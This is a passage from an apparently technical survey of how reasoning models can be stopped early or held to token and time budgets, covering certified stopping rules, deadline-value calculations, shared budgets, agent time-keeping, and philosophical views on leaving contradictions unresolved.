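To estimate the risk, the operator needs a calibration set, which is a sample of questions with known answers. The questions come from the same source as those the system will later receive, and none were used to train the rule. The model reasons about each question in full, and the software records the answer the model would have given under each candidate threshold.

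A method called Learn-then-Test, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, then decides which candidates are safe enough. Dong and colleagues apply it in these steps:

1. List the candidates from the most cautious to the most aggressive before looking at the calibration results.
2. Count how many of the *n* calibration questions the first candidate loses. Call this number *k*.
3. Calculate the probability of losing *k* or fewer if the true risk were exactly at the limit.
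4. If that probability is 5% or less, certify the candidate and test the next one. At the first failure, stop testing.
5. Use the cheapest certified candidate. If there is none, or none is cheaper than the full trace, let the model finish its reasoning.

Suppose there are 500 calibration questions, the limit is 5% and the operator wants 95% confidence. For a rule with a true risk of exactly 5%, the number of lost questions follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of losing *k* or fewer is

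P(*X* ≤ *k*) = Σ C(500, *i*) · 0.05^*i* · 0.95^(500−*i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *k*.

For *k* = 16 this is 0.0343, and for *k* = 17 it is 0.0559. The rule may therefore lose at most 16 questions, or 3.2% of the set. Allowing 25 losses, exactly 5%, would be too lenient, because a rule with a true risk of 5% would lose 25 or fewer about 55% of the time.

Here is how the test might go for a series of fixed token budgets.

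| Budget (tokens) | Questions lost out of 500 | Probability if the true risk were 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4 | Below 0.001 | Certified |
| 6,000 | 9 | Below 0.001 | Certified |
| 4,000 | 15 | 0.020 | Certified |
| 3,000 | 22 | 0.31 | Fails |
| 2,000 | – | – | Not tested |

The operator would use 4,000 tokens. Each extra test gives an unsafe rule another chance to pass by luck, but testing in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure keeps the probability of certifying any unsafe rule at or below 5%. An operator who wants to test two kinds of rule has to divide that 5% between them. At 2.5% each, the limit in this example drops to 15 lost questions.

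*Thought Calibration*, by Wu and colleagues (2025), was an early application of Learn-then-Test to reasoning models. It uses linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, to predict whether the current answer matches the one the model would eventually give. Learn-then-Test sets the threshold that this prediction must reach before reasoning stops.

### Giving up on problems that look unsolvable

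Rules that wait for confidence or stability use the most reasoning on problems the model can't solve, as EAT did on GPQA. *Conformal Thinking* adds a second threshold. The system answers when the model's confidence rises above the upper threshold and abandons the problem when confidence falls below the lower one.

A constant lower threshold would end the reasoning only if the model started with low confidence or became less confident as it went on. The method therefore raises the lower threshold over time, so that the model has to make progress to be allowed to continue. After ω tokens out of a maximum of *B*, the required confidence is

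*l* + (*u* − *l*) / (1 + e^(−*c*(ω − *sB*))),

which climbs from near *l* to near *u* along an S-shaped curve. The constant *s* sets where the climb happens and *c* how steep it is. Suppose the maximum is 10,000 tokens, *l* is 0, *u* is 0.9, *s* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.001. The model then needs a confidence of only 0.04 to continue at 2,000 tokens, but 0.45 at 5,000 and 0.86 at 8,000.

An error at the upper threshold is a wrong answer, and an error at the lower one is stopping work on a problem that the model would have solved. The penalty for stopping too early is the share of the remaining steps, including the current one, at which a trial answer would have been right. If the system stops at step 6 of 10 and the model would have been right only at steps 9 and 10, the penalty is 2 out of 5, or 0.4. The user can set a separate limit on the average of each error.

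Wang and colleagues add a safety margin to the error rate observed in calibration instead of using Learn-then-Test. The margin is larger for smaller samples. They tested this on AIME problems, using 40 random splits of the data with about 50 calibration problems in each. The error rate on new problems stayed below the chosen limit when thresholds were set with the margin, but often exceeded that limit when they were set without it.

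Giving up is more useful when more of the problems are beyond the model. Wang and colleagues mixed AIME and GPQA questions with solvable-to-unsolvable ratios of 3:1, 1:1 and 1:3. In the first mix, the upper threshold alone achieved most of the savings. In the other two, many traces under that rule ran to the maximum length, and adding the lower threshold gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens. The value of computation also favors giving up on such problems.

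A problem counts as "unsolvable" here if the model didn't reach the right answer within its maximum budget, so a stronger model, or the same model with a larger budget, might solve it. The guarantee for the two thresholds together is looser than for one. The method sets the upper threshold first, then adds the lower one and assumes that this doesn't interfere with the upper. The lower threshold was harder to control when the calibration problems needed shorter traces than the later problems.

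### Learned rules against a fixed budget

Researchers usually report how many tokens a stopping rule saves compared with letting the model finish. Dong and colleagues argue that this overstates the rules' value, because a fixed budget also saves tokens and is much simpler. They certified both stopping rules and fixed budgets with Learn-then-Test, at a 5% limit and 95% confidence, and then compared them.

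LearnStop, a learned stopping rule, gets a trial answer at up to 14 points in the reasoning trace. At each point, a simple classifier estimates the probability that stopping is safe, using features such as the model's confidence, whether the answer has repeated and how often words like "wait" appear. Stopping counts as safe if the trial answer is right or if the model would have been wrong anyway. A fixed budget cuts every trace off at the same length and needs only one extra answer.

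Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the fixed budget saved an average of 20.5% of tokens and the learned rule saved 22.7%, but the difference between them varied widely.

| Test and model | Saved by fixed budget | Saved by learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% |
| MATH-500, R1-Qwen-7B | 22.9% | 18.8% |
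| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% |

The fixed budget did best on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, where the models got 18% to 41% of the questions wrong even with full traces. Stopping early on those questions loses no right answers, and a fixed budget cuts short all the long traces among them without having to identify them. On GPQA Diamond, however, about one in ten of the right answers settled only after roughly 6,000 tokens or more. A fixed budget long enough for those questions saves few tokens on the rest.

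Rules based on a single signal did worse. Dong and colleagues tested confidence, entropy, jumps in confidence and repeated answers, and certified the four together as one policy. That policy saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. A signal that sometimes indicates confidence in a wrong answer can meet a 5% limit only with a cautious threshold, which rarely stops a trace early. The tested rules were simplified versions of the published methods, and the entropy rule used the level of entropy, whereas EAT uses its variance. The result still weakens claims based only on savings compared with a full trace.

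The cost of trial answers can also reverse the ranking. When the system could reuse its stored copy of the prefix, trial answers added only 0.8% to 7.2% to the reasoning tokens. When it had to resend the prefix at a quarter of the output price, LearnStop with all 14 checks saved nothing for Qwen3-32B on either GSM8K or MMLU-Pro, while the fixed budget still saved 23.6% and 25.5%.

An operator who doesn't know which kind of rule will save more can certify both on the same calibration set and use whichever does. With stored prefixes, this saved 23.7% on average, slightly more than using either kind everywhere. It saved much less than the better rule in one case, GPQA Diamond with Qwen3-32B, which had only 99 calibration questions.

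Training the model to reason less, as Settle does, can save more tokens than the certified rules, but without a stated error rate. Dong and colleagues tested AdaptThink, a version of R1-Qwen-7B trained to skip reasoning on easy questions. On MATH-500, it used 56.3% fewer tokens than the original model and lost 3.4% of questions. The best certified rule on the original model saved 24.9%. On MMLU-Pro, AdaptThink lost 9.5% of questions, nearly twice the limit set for the certified rules.

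### What the guarantee covers

A certified limit of 5% applies to the average over all questions. It doesn't guarantee any single answer, and the losses can fall mostly on one kind of question. Suppose 2% of expense reports have totals that don't match their items. A rule that always stopped before the model added up the items could fail on all of those reports and still meet the limit, as long as its other losses stayed below 3% of all reports.

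The 95% confidence refers to the choice of calibration questions. If an operator repeated the procedure with many different samples, at most about one in 20 runs would certify a rule that exceeds the limit. The guarantee measures loss against the model's own full reasoning, so a model that is wrong 40% of the time with a full trace can still be wrong that often, or somewhat more, under a certified rule. *Conformal Thinking* uses a stricter definition for its upper threshold and counts every wrong answer given at that threshold, so a 5% limit means different things in the two papers.

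The guarantee holds only while new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Dong and colleagues certified rules on one benchmark and used them on another, in 44 pairings. The fixed budget and the learned rule each exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of them, even though the learned rule adapts to each question. With Qwen3-8B, rules certified on the school mathematics of GSM8K lost more than 21% of questions on the harder MATH-500. Moving from long problems to short ones rarely broke the limit, but the rules then saved far fewer tokens than they could have.

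Recalibrating on the new questions brought the average risk back below 5% in every pairing. It is hard to know when to recalibrate, because when a system stops the model early, the operator never learns what answer the model would have reached. To check, the operator has to let the model finish on a sample of requests and know the right answers to them. For expense reports, somebody would have to decide at least 59 reports correctly by hand, and with a sample that small, the rule would pass only if it lost none of them.

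## Deadlines and budgets shared between tasks

The stopping rules described so far mostly assume that an answer loses value gradually as it is delayed, and they give each question its own budget. Neither assumption always holds. An answer that misses a hard deadline by a second may be worth nothing, and when several questions share one budget, tokens used on one question are unavailable for the others.

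### When a late answer is worth nothing

Some chemical reactions have to stop after 35 seconds, even if a model is still reasoning about them. If no valid answer has arrived by then, the laboratory's software carries out its fallback action. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) measured how such deadlines affect the value of reasoning, using simulated decisions about samples of optical fibre and quantum dots (tiny semiconductor particles).

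In the main experiments, the model receives one, three or five noisy measurements of a sample and must accept or reject it. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point and accepting a bad one loses 1. Rejecting, the fallback action, earns 0, apart from a negligible deduction for removing the sample. Because the researchers specified every possible hidden state of the sample, they could calculate the exact probability *p* that it was good. On average, accepting earns 2*p* − 1 points more than rejecting, which is 0.8 when *p* is 0.9.

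An answer therefore adds value only if it arrives in time and differs from the fallback. A model that replies "reject" within a second adds nothing, because the software would have rejected the sample anyway. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 answered directly and rejected a sample that was almost certainly good. When it reasoned first, it accepted the sample, but it missed the 2.1-second deadline and the software rejected the sample.

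### The covariance formula

A developer might measure how often answers arrive on time and how much answers are worth on average, then multiply the two to estimate the value the model delivers. The estimate is wrong if slow answers are worth more or less than quick ones.

Suppose every answer is valid, the average answer is worth 0.2 more than the fallback, and half of the answers arrive in time. Multiplying gives an estimated gain of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 per decision. But the model may be slowest on the cases where it helps most. For example, on-time answers might be worth 0.05 more than the fallback and late ones 0.35 more. The average is still 0.2, but the system uses only the on-time answers, so the actual gain is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the estimate.

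To express the error in general, let π be the share of answers that are valid. For each valid answer, *T* is 1 if it arrives in time and 0 if it is late, and *v* is its gain over the fallback. The prediction exceeds the delivered value by

*B* = π E[*T*] E[*v*] − π E[*Tv*] = −π Cov(*T*, *v*).

The covariance, Cov(*T*, *v*), is negative when on-time answers tend to be worth less than late ones, which makes *B* positive. If *t* is the on-time share of valid answers, their average gain is *t* · *v*on + (1 − *t*) · *v*late. Multiplying this by *t* and subtracting the delivered gain, *t* · *v*on, leaves

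*B* = π · *t*(1 − *t*)(*v*late − *v*on).

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.075, the difference between 0.1 and 0.025. The error is zero if every answer is on time, if none are, or if late and on-time answers have the same average value. Otherwise, the developer has to record each answer's value together with its arrival time, because measuring the two averages more precisely doesn't remove the error.

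### What a short deadline did to Claude Haiku 5.5

Reasoning improved Haiku's decisions when time didn't matter. Across 1,200 cases, low-effort thinking cut the average loss relative to the best possible action from 0.268 to 0.057. Much of this gain came from reducing one kind of mistake: in fast mode, the model often asked to continue working on the sample when it should have accepted, even though no time remained.

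The next experiment removed that option. With a 60-second limit, thinking mode scored 0.123 more points per decision than fast mode. With a 2.1-second limit, its advantage was only 0.005, because only 54.5% of its answers arrived in time, compared with 98.8% of fast mode's.

The model wrote new answers for each deadline, so the answers themselves might have changed. To rule this out, Barazandeh and colleagues recorded one fast and one thinking answer for each of 1,200 new cases and worked out which would have met a 2.1-second deadline.

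| | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on time | 96.3% | 45.3% |
| Average gain, all answers | 0.050 | 0.161 |
| Average gain, on-time answers | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Average gain, late answers | 0.044 | 0.251 |
| On-time rate × average gain | 0.048 | 0.073 |
| Gain delivered per decision | 0.048 | 0.023 |

Thinking mode delivered less than half as much as fast mode, although it comes out well ahead in the simple calculation. Of the on-time answers in thinking mode, 96% contained no thinking tokens, so the model had in effect answered directly. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens gained about 0.53 on average, but none met the deadline.

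Part of the error came from mixing different kinds of cases. When the researchers compared similar cases, the calculation still overstated thinking's advantage by 0.024 per decision (95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.032). A repeat on 300 new cases found an overstatement of 0.019. In that repeat, however, thinking delivered slightly more than fast mode, though the difference could be chance. The bias in the calculation is therefore better established than the ranking of the two modes. The data don't show whether the extra reasoning made the late answers valuable, or whether the cases that took longest were those where a good answer was worth most.

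Whether the calculation overstates or understates thinking's advantage depends on what the software does with a sample when no answer arrives in time. When the researchers rescored the same answers as though the software accepted every such sample, the calculation understated the advantage at 4 and 6 seconds.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed neither effect clearly. Its average loss was 0.062 in fast mode and 0.047 with thinking, and a longer deadline raised thinking's advantage by 0.015 points. Both differences were within the margin of error. Sonnet's fast answers were already about as good as Haiku's reasoned ones, so thinking may have had little room to improve them. The margins are wide enough that either effect could still be a few hundredths of a point.

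The best model also changed with the deadline. In a test that deliberately included many difficult cases, Sonnet in fast mode delivered the most value by 2.1 seconds, at 0.284 per decision. Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking delivered only 0.047, although its answers would have been worth 0.454 if all of them had counted. From 10 seconds onwards, Opus was at or near the top. But choosing by the simple calculation led to a different model than choosing by delivered value in only 4 of 42 combinations of deadline and sample value. An operator who uses the simple calculation may therefore pick the right model but misjudge its value.

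### Busy servers and spare answers

A busy server delays answers without changing how the model reasons. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor and sent it bursts of simultaneous requests. When the burst size rose from 8 requests to 56, the share of thinking-mode answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4% (one answer out of 72).

The larger burst tripled the server's total output but halved the speed of each thinking answer, from 35.8 tokens a second to 17.4. If an answer's first token appears after *t*₀ seconds and the rest follow at *r* tokens a second, an answer of *n* tokens meets a deadline of *s* seconds when roughly

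*n* ≤ *r*(*s* − *t*₀).

With 8 requests, *t*₀ was about 2 seconds, which left room for about 1,500 tokens; with 56 requests, it was about 10 seconds, which left room for about 600. The thinking answers averaged around 1,400 tokens, while the fast answers were seven tokens long and all arrived in time. An operator who watched only total output would have thought the busy server was doing better.

Simultaneous bursts are a harsh test. When the researchers instead ran up to 56 simulated laboratories at once with the model's thinking turned off, the processor still had spare capacity.

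One safeguard is to request a fast answer and a thinking answer at the same time. The system uses the thinking answer if it arrives in time, otherwise the fast one, and the fallback if neither arrives in time. On recorded answers, this method scored 0.0077 points more per decision than the better of the two modes alone, at 1.78 times the cost of using only the thinking mode. A live test was inconclusive.

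### Several questions, one budget

When questions share a token budget, another reasoning step on one question is worthwhile only if the same tokens wouldn't gain more on another. Suppose a model has 6,000 tokens for three questions. The first takes 5,000 tokens and is worth 5 points, the second takes 3,000 and is worth 10, and the third takes 2,000 and is worth 8. The model scores 5 if it works in order, because it runs out of tokens during the second question, and 18 if it skips the first.

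Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make such choices in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*. They gave seven open-weight models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. The prompt stated the value of each problem and a single token budget for the whole exam, and the models could work in any order and skip problems. The researchers used the question numbers in each trace to estimate how many tokens went to each problem.

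The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The share of problems attempted covers the five models the researchers ran themselves, and a problem counts as attempted only if the model did more than mention it in passing.

| | 5 problems | 10 problems | 20 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens used and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens used and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
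| Tokens used and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Share of problems attempted | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Score compared with an equal split | +2.6 points | −0.4 points | −5.0 points |

Models mostly worked through the problems in order, and in longer exams they used more of the budget on the early ones. Point values made almost no difference. Harder problems got more tokens, though less so in longer exams. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that models keep going once they start a hard problem, without deciding in advance to give it more tokens.

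The models also chose badly which problems to attempt. In one set of ten-problem exams, they picked the problems offering the most points per token no more often than if they had chosen at random. They used about a third of their tokens on problems that the same model had failed even with up to 40,960 tokens for that problem alone.

The order of the problems could therefore change the score. In exams where the hardest problems were worth least, putting them first lowered the scores of the two largest models, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, by 16 to 19 points compared with putting them last. The smaller models mostly scored about the same either way.

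In 20-problem exams, telling the models to plan their use of the budget raised the share of problems attempted by the five smaller models from 40% to 54%. But the correlation between the tokens used on a problem and its point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08, so the models spread their effort more evenly without directing it to the valuable problems.

A simple remedy is for the software to divide the budget equally and send each problem separately. All seven models scored higher this way in 20-problem exams. Some of that gain may have come from keeping the problems from interfering with each other. In five-problem exams, the shared budget worked slightly better, perhaps because it let models finish a few problems properly.

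The study tests models on mathematics and, on a smaller scale, on predicting the output of Python functions, where they followed the order of the questions almost exactly. It includes no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it doesn't show whether the leading commercial models have the same weakness.

### Making allocation a separate step

An agent can also treat allocation as a task in its own right. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built an agent with a controller that assigns work to other model calls, called workers. The controller repeats four steps:

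1. It updates a short summary of what the work has established so far.
2. It lists possible next steps without being told the remaining budget, so that it doesn't rule out expensive ideas too early.
3. It compares the options with the remaining budget and picks the one that seems most worth its cost.
4. It writes instructions for the workers and gives them the earlier results they need, or it stops and submits an answer.

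Step 3 resembles a value-of-computation estimate, but the model makes a judgement in words instead of calculating a number. The controller's own calls count towards the budget.

The researchers compared this agent with one that used the same workers but chose each action in a single model call that included the full history. In the main test, the limit was 100 model calls per problem on three reasoning benchmarks and 1,200 on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour. The agent with the separate controller scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, though one lead was only 0.4 points. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, it scored 71.5%, compared with 63.7% for the simpler agent.

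The controller's overhead hurt performance at small budgets. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 400 calls on ProgramBench, the agent scored 56.6%, while the simpler agent scored 62.7%. With 1,200 calls, it led by 67.2% to 65.3%. Horvitz described this overhead, which comes from deciding how to reason, in 1987.

The results don't show that explicit allocation alone caused the improvement, because the new agent also kept a shorter summary of its work and used its memory differently. The simpler agent also often stopped early, and with GPT-5.5 it used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls. Dahal and colleagues divided a budget among steps of one task, and nobody has shown that such a controller would choose better among exam problems.

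### Why seconds are harder to manage than turns

A model can keep to a time limit only if it can tell how much time has passed. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents negotiating a job offer. The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and the software deducted the time it would take to speak each message at 150 words a minute.

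Two GPT-5.1-chat-latest agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when each message also showed the seconds remaining. When the limit was five to nine turns instead, they reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. The agents could evidently negotiate, but they handled a limit in seconds badly.

Part of the reason is that an agent can count the messages in the conversation but has to estimate how long each one took. The agents knew the speaking rate, so they could have worked out that a typical 93-word message took about 37 seconds and that at most eight would fit in 300 seconds. But they had no clock, and the time the model took to generate each message also counted toward the limit.

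Tokens fall in between. A token count depends only on what the model writes, and training can teach a model to hit a requested length, as Aggarwal and Welleck showed with L1. Converting tokens to seconds requires knowing the machine's speed. In the server experiment, generating an answer of about 1,400 tokens took an average of 37 seconds with a small burst and 77 seconds with a large one. However, none of these studies directly compares token limits with time limits, and the exam results show that models can manage a token limit badly too.

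The lack of a clock explains only part of the agents' difficulty with deadlines. A message that urged them to hurry, without giving any number, led to more deals than the countdown did. An agent also has to act on the time it has left, for example by accepting a reasonable offer. Turn limits make that easier, because a long message uses no more turns than a short one.

Sehgal and colleagues also told agents to estimate how much time had passed before making each move. The deal rate rose from 1.7% to 35.7% for GPT-5.1-chat-latest and from 43.3% to 55.7% for GPT-4.1, but fell slightly for GPT-5-mini. The researchers did not test what causes these differences.

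Reasoning can use up the available time. The small model Qwen3-8B reached deals in 31% of negotiations with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it generated about 2,500 reasoning tokens per message and reached no deals.

### When tools take up the time

For an agent that uses tools, the length of the reasoning trace can say little about how long a task will take. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the total time as

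*t*total = Σ *t*gen + Σ *t*tool,

where *t*gen is the time the model spends generating text in each step and *t*tool is the time it waits for a tool. If each tool call takes 50 seconds, a 10-minute limit allows at most 12 calls however briefly the model reasons, so it should make each one count. If tools respond at once, shorter reasoning leaves time for more attempts.

The best model size can change for the same reason. In one text adventure game with instant responses and a time limit of 50 to 120 seconds, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat the 32-billion-parameter one because it could make more moves. When each move took about 50 seconds, the larger model did best in all four games tested.

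Ma and colleagues also gave models three-quarters of the time they normally took on a problem, along with a tool that reported the elapsed time. On the MATH benchmark, GPT-5.1 finished within the limit on 34% of problems and checked the time on only 8%. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B to manage its time. On MATH, the share of problems it finished in time rose from 48% to 56%, and its accuracy rose from 42% to 52%. On AIME, the share finished in time rose from 30% to 53%, and accuracy rose from 27% to 33%.

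The training gave nothing for a late answer and a small fixed reward, *r*f, for a wrong answer in time. A right answer within the limit *T* earned

*R* = *r*f + *r* + λ sin(π*t* / 2*T*),

where *r* is the reward for being right, *t* is the time taken and λ sets the size of a bonus for using the available time. Finishing at half the limit earns about 71% of the bonus, and finishing at 90% earns about 99%. The model therefore gains by continuing after it has the right answer, whereas the value of computation would have it stop. The bonus makes sense when extra time usually improves the answer, but otherwise it can teach a model to fill time.

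### Agents that work for a set time

Newer agents can check a clock, and some keep to a schedule much better than others. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to work on each of 222 tasks for a stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. The tasks included exam questions, programming and automated research. Each agent did every task three times, with a different period each time. The agents were Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, and two GPT models, running in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

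| Agent | Finished within 5% of the requested time | Early | Late | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the request. Running Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code changed the results much less than switching models did, so the difference comes mainly from the models.

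Even Astra would be unreliable with a hard deadline, since at least a third of its runs went over the requested time. But Astra was told to work for the full period, not to finish before it ended, and most of the overruns were small. An operator who needs an answer by a fixed time could therefore ask it to work for a shorter period.

An agent can finish on time without using the time well. In 49 of Astra's on-time runs on agent tasks, the agent was still doing useful work near the end in 11 runs, rechecked earlier work in 24, and appeared to finish early and then wait in 14. The longest requested time was typically 16 times the shortest, but it raised the score on only about a quarter of tasks.

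To divide a budget among tasks, an agent also has to estimate how long each will take. All three agents usually overestimated this. Sol's typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 3.8, Astra's by 2.9 and Fable's by 2.6. An agent can therefore work for about as long as it is asked to and still misjudge how much time a task needs.

The agents were better at judging how long a finished task had taken, but only when the record contained clues such as timestamps. After Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed these clues, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and the other two agents' errors reached about 2.6. This supports the view that models infer elapsed time from clues in the text and have no internal sense of it.

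### Answers given in a hurry

Telling a model about a deadline can make its answer worse as well as faster. According to Barazandeh and colleagues, *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models under time pressure can stop reasoning and answer incorrectly. Ma and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5.1 cut its reasoning very short under time limits and lost accuracy.

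A hurried mistake arrives in time, so the system acts on it instead of using the fallback, as it would if the answer were late. If the fallback is safe, such as rejecting a sample, the mistake can do more harm than no answer. The laboratory scoring deducts a full point for a wrongly accepted sample, while a late answer loses only what the right one would have added.

A stated deadline doesn't always have much effect. When Barazandeh and colleagues told Haiku and Opus the actual deadline instead of 60 seconds, delivered value changed by an estimated 0.02 points per decision at most, though the margins of error allow for changes of up to about 0.05.

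Lower effort can help when time is short. *Gaia2* (Froger and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents did worse at higher effort in time-sensitive scenarios. *Shorter reasoning, earlier answers?* (Carlon and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the advantage of lower effort under a 512-token limit to finishing earlier. Under such a limit, a model may also have to answer with a contradiction unresolved.

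## Whether it can be rational to leave a known contradiction standing

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person who has noticed a contradiction can rationally leave it unresolved. The usual view is that nobody should knowingly keep beliefs that can't all be true, because at least one of them must be false. The Princeton philosopher Gilbert Harman was one of the best-known critics of that view.

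### Harman and the limits of time

Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, argues that people confuse reasoning with proof. A proof only adds conclusions to its premises. Reasoning, as he defines it, is a procedure for revising beliefs, so a person may end up rejecting a belief they started with. For example, *p* and "if *p* then *q*" always imply *q*, but someone who believes both premises shouldn't always believe *q*. They should drop a premise if *q* is absurd, and they may have no reason to think about *q* at all if it is trivial.

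Harman treats "avoid inconsistency" as a rule of thumb with exceptions. Someone who finds a conflict in their beliefs may see no easy way to fix it and lack the time or ability to work out the best change. In that case, they should at least sometimes "simply acquiesce in the contradiction while trying to keep it fairly ...". He developed the argument in *Change in View* (1986), adding that a person who keeps inconsistent beliefs should avoid drawing conclusions that exploit the inconsistency.

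This advice comes from a conflict between two aims, coherence and conservatism. Coherence includes having beliefs that explain each other, and inconsistency is an extreme failure of it. Conservatism means changing beliefs only for a positive reason, and then as little as possible. A person who tried to remove every threat of inconsistency might have to abandon too many beliefs they had good reason to hold.

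Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, argued that to count as an agent, a creature must remove some of the inconsistencies that arise in its beliefs but need not remove them all, which no real agent could do. A truth table lists every combination of true and false, so using one to check 140 unrelated statements for consistency would take 2^140 rows, or about 1.4 × 10^42. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, philosophers rarely discuss exactly how much a person can check, although the answer could affect what a theory of rationality should require.

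A reasoner that can check only so much has an excuse for contradictions it hasn't found. It has less of an excuse for a known contradiction, because it no longer has to search for it. It still has to work out which claim to give up, though, and that can also take a lot of reasoning.

### The preface and the lottery

Two paradoxes suggest that even someone with unlimited time might rationally keep inconsistent beliefs. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a writer who believes every statement in their long book, *s*₁ to *sₙ*. Readers found mistakes in the writer's earlier books, so the writer also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. The writer knows that these *n* + 1 beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable.

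Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims and the writer is right to be 99% sure of each. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The writer should therefore be about 95% sure that the book contains a mistake, without knowing where it is.

Makinson concluded that each belief is rational but the whole set is not, so the writer must change the set. He called this consequence "perhaps unwelcome" and did not explain which belief the writer should give up. Williams (1987), in *The Preface Paradox Dissolved*, states that the writer seems to have a duty to give up a belief that he has a right to keep. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, later accepted that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and proposed criteria for when a person may reasonably keep them.

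Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, published in 1961, produces a similar conflict without appealing to past mistakes. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Suppose it is rational to accept any claim with a probability above 0.99. Each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing, so it is rational to accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on through all 1,000. Together these claims imply that no ticket will win, but it is also rational to accept that one will.

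The paradox depends on three principles:

- It is rational to accept a claim that is very likely to be true.
- It is rational to accept "A and B" if it is rational to accept A and rational to accept B.
- It is irrational to accept claims that one knows to be inconsistent.

Kyburg rejected the principle about combining claims. The chance that tickets 1 to 9 all lose is 0.991, which is above the threshold. Adding ticket 10 lowers it to 0.990, which is not above the threshold, and the chance that all 1,000 lose is zero. So a person can accept each claim without accepting the combination. Other philosophers reject the principle about likely claims, because they think a ticket holder should believe only that the ticket will very probably lose.

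### Why the number of claims matters

Richard Foley, who defended justified inconsistent beliefs from 1979 onwards, took belief to be confidence above some threshold short of certainty. On that account, we should expect justified beliefs to conflict in the lottery and preface cases. One objection is that if inconsistency is tolerable, nobody can refute a position by showing that it leads to a contradiction. Foley replied that such a refutation still works when the conflict involves only a few claims, because there is then a strong reason to doubt one of them.

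A short calculation supports that reply. If *n* claims can't all be true, the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 1, so at least one claim has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being false. The book makes 301 claims that can't all be true, counting the one in the preface, so 1/*n* is only about 0.3%. A person can be more than 99% sure of every claim in an inconsistent set only if the set has more than 100 claims.

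The employee's expense report contains five claims: that each of the three amounts is right, that the list is complete, and that the stated total is right. These can't all be true, so anyone who has seen the mismatch should give at least one of them a 20% or greater chance of being false, and can't reasonably be 90% sure of each. The preface paradox therefore doesn't support believing all five. Any defence of leaving the report alone has to appeal to the effort of fixing it.

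### Beliefs in separate fragments

Some philosophers doubt that a person with inconsistent beliefs uses them all at once. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan discusses an example from David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. In Egan's version, Lewis points north correctly by one map when he is on the street and by a conflicting map when he is on the train, but he never acts as if Princeton had an impossible geography. Egan therefore describes Lewis's beliefs as an atlas of internally consistent maps, with different maps guiding different actions.

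Egan argues that this arrangement can sometimes be better than a unified set of beliefs. If a person can't get rid of an unreliable way of forming beliefs, keeping the beliefs it produces separate limits how many other beliefs and actions they affect. A student persuaded by a philosophical argument that nothing causes anything might defend that view in a seminar but still rely on causes when playing billiards.

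Fragments explain unnoticed contradictions better than noticed ones. Once Lewis compares his two maps, he can check a compass and correct one of them. Egan thinks a good response to a discovered conflict is to weigh the evidence for each belief and drop the one with less support, but says that philosophers still lack general rules for doing this.

Separation also has a drawback, because a decision may need information from both sides. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, argues that it is sometimes better to reason from the whole inconsistent set than from only a consistent part of it. One of her examples is that people think of objects as solid and also as mostly empty space. Scientists seem to need both views of the same objects.

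### The case for repair

The simplest argument for repairing a known contradiction is that at least one of the contradictory beliefs must be false. But giving up beliefs can also discard true ones. The writer with 300 claims, each 99% likely to be true, should expect about three mistakes. Abandoning the whole book would remove about three false claims and 297 true ones.

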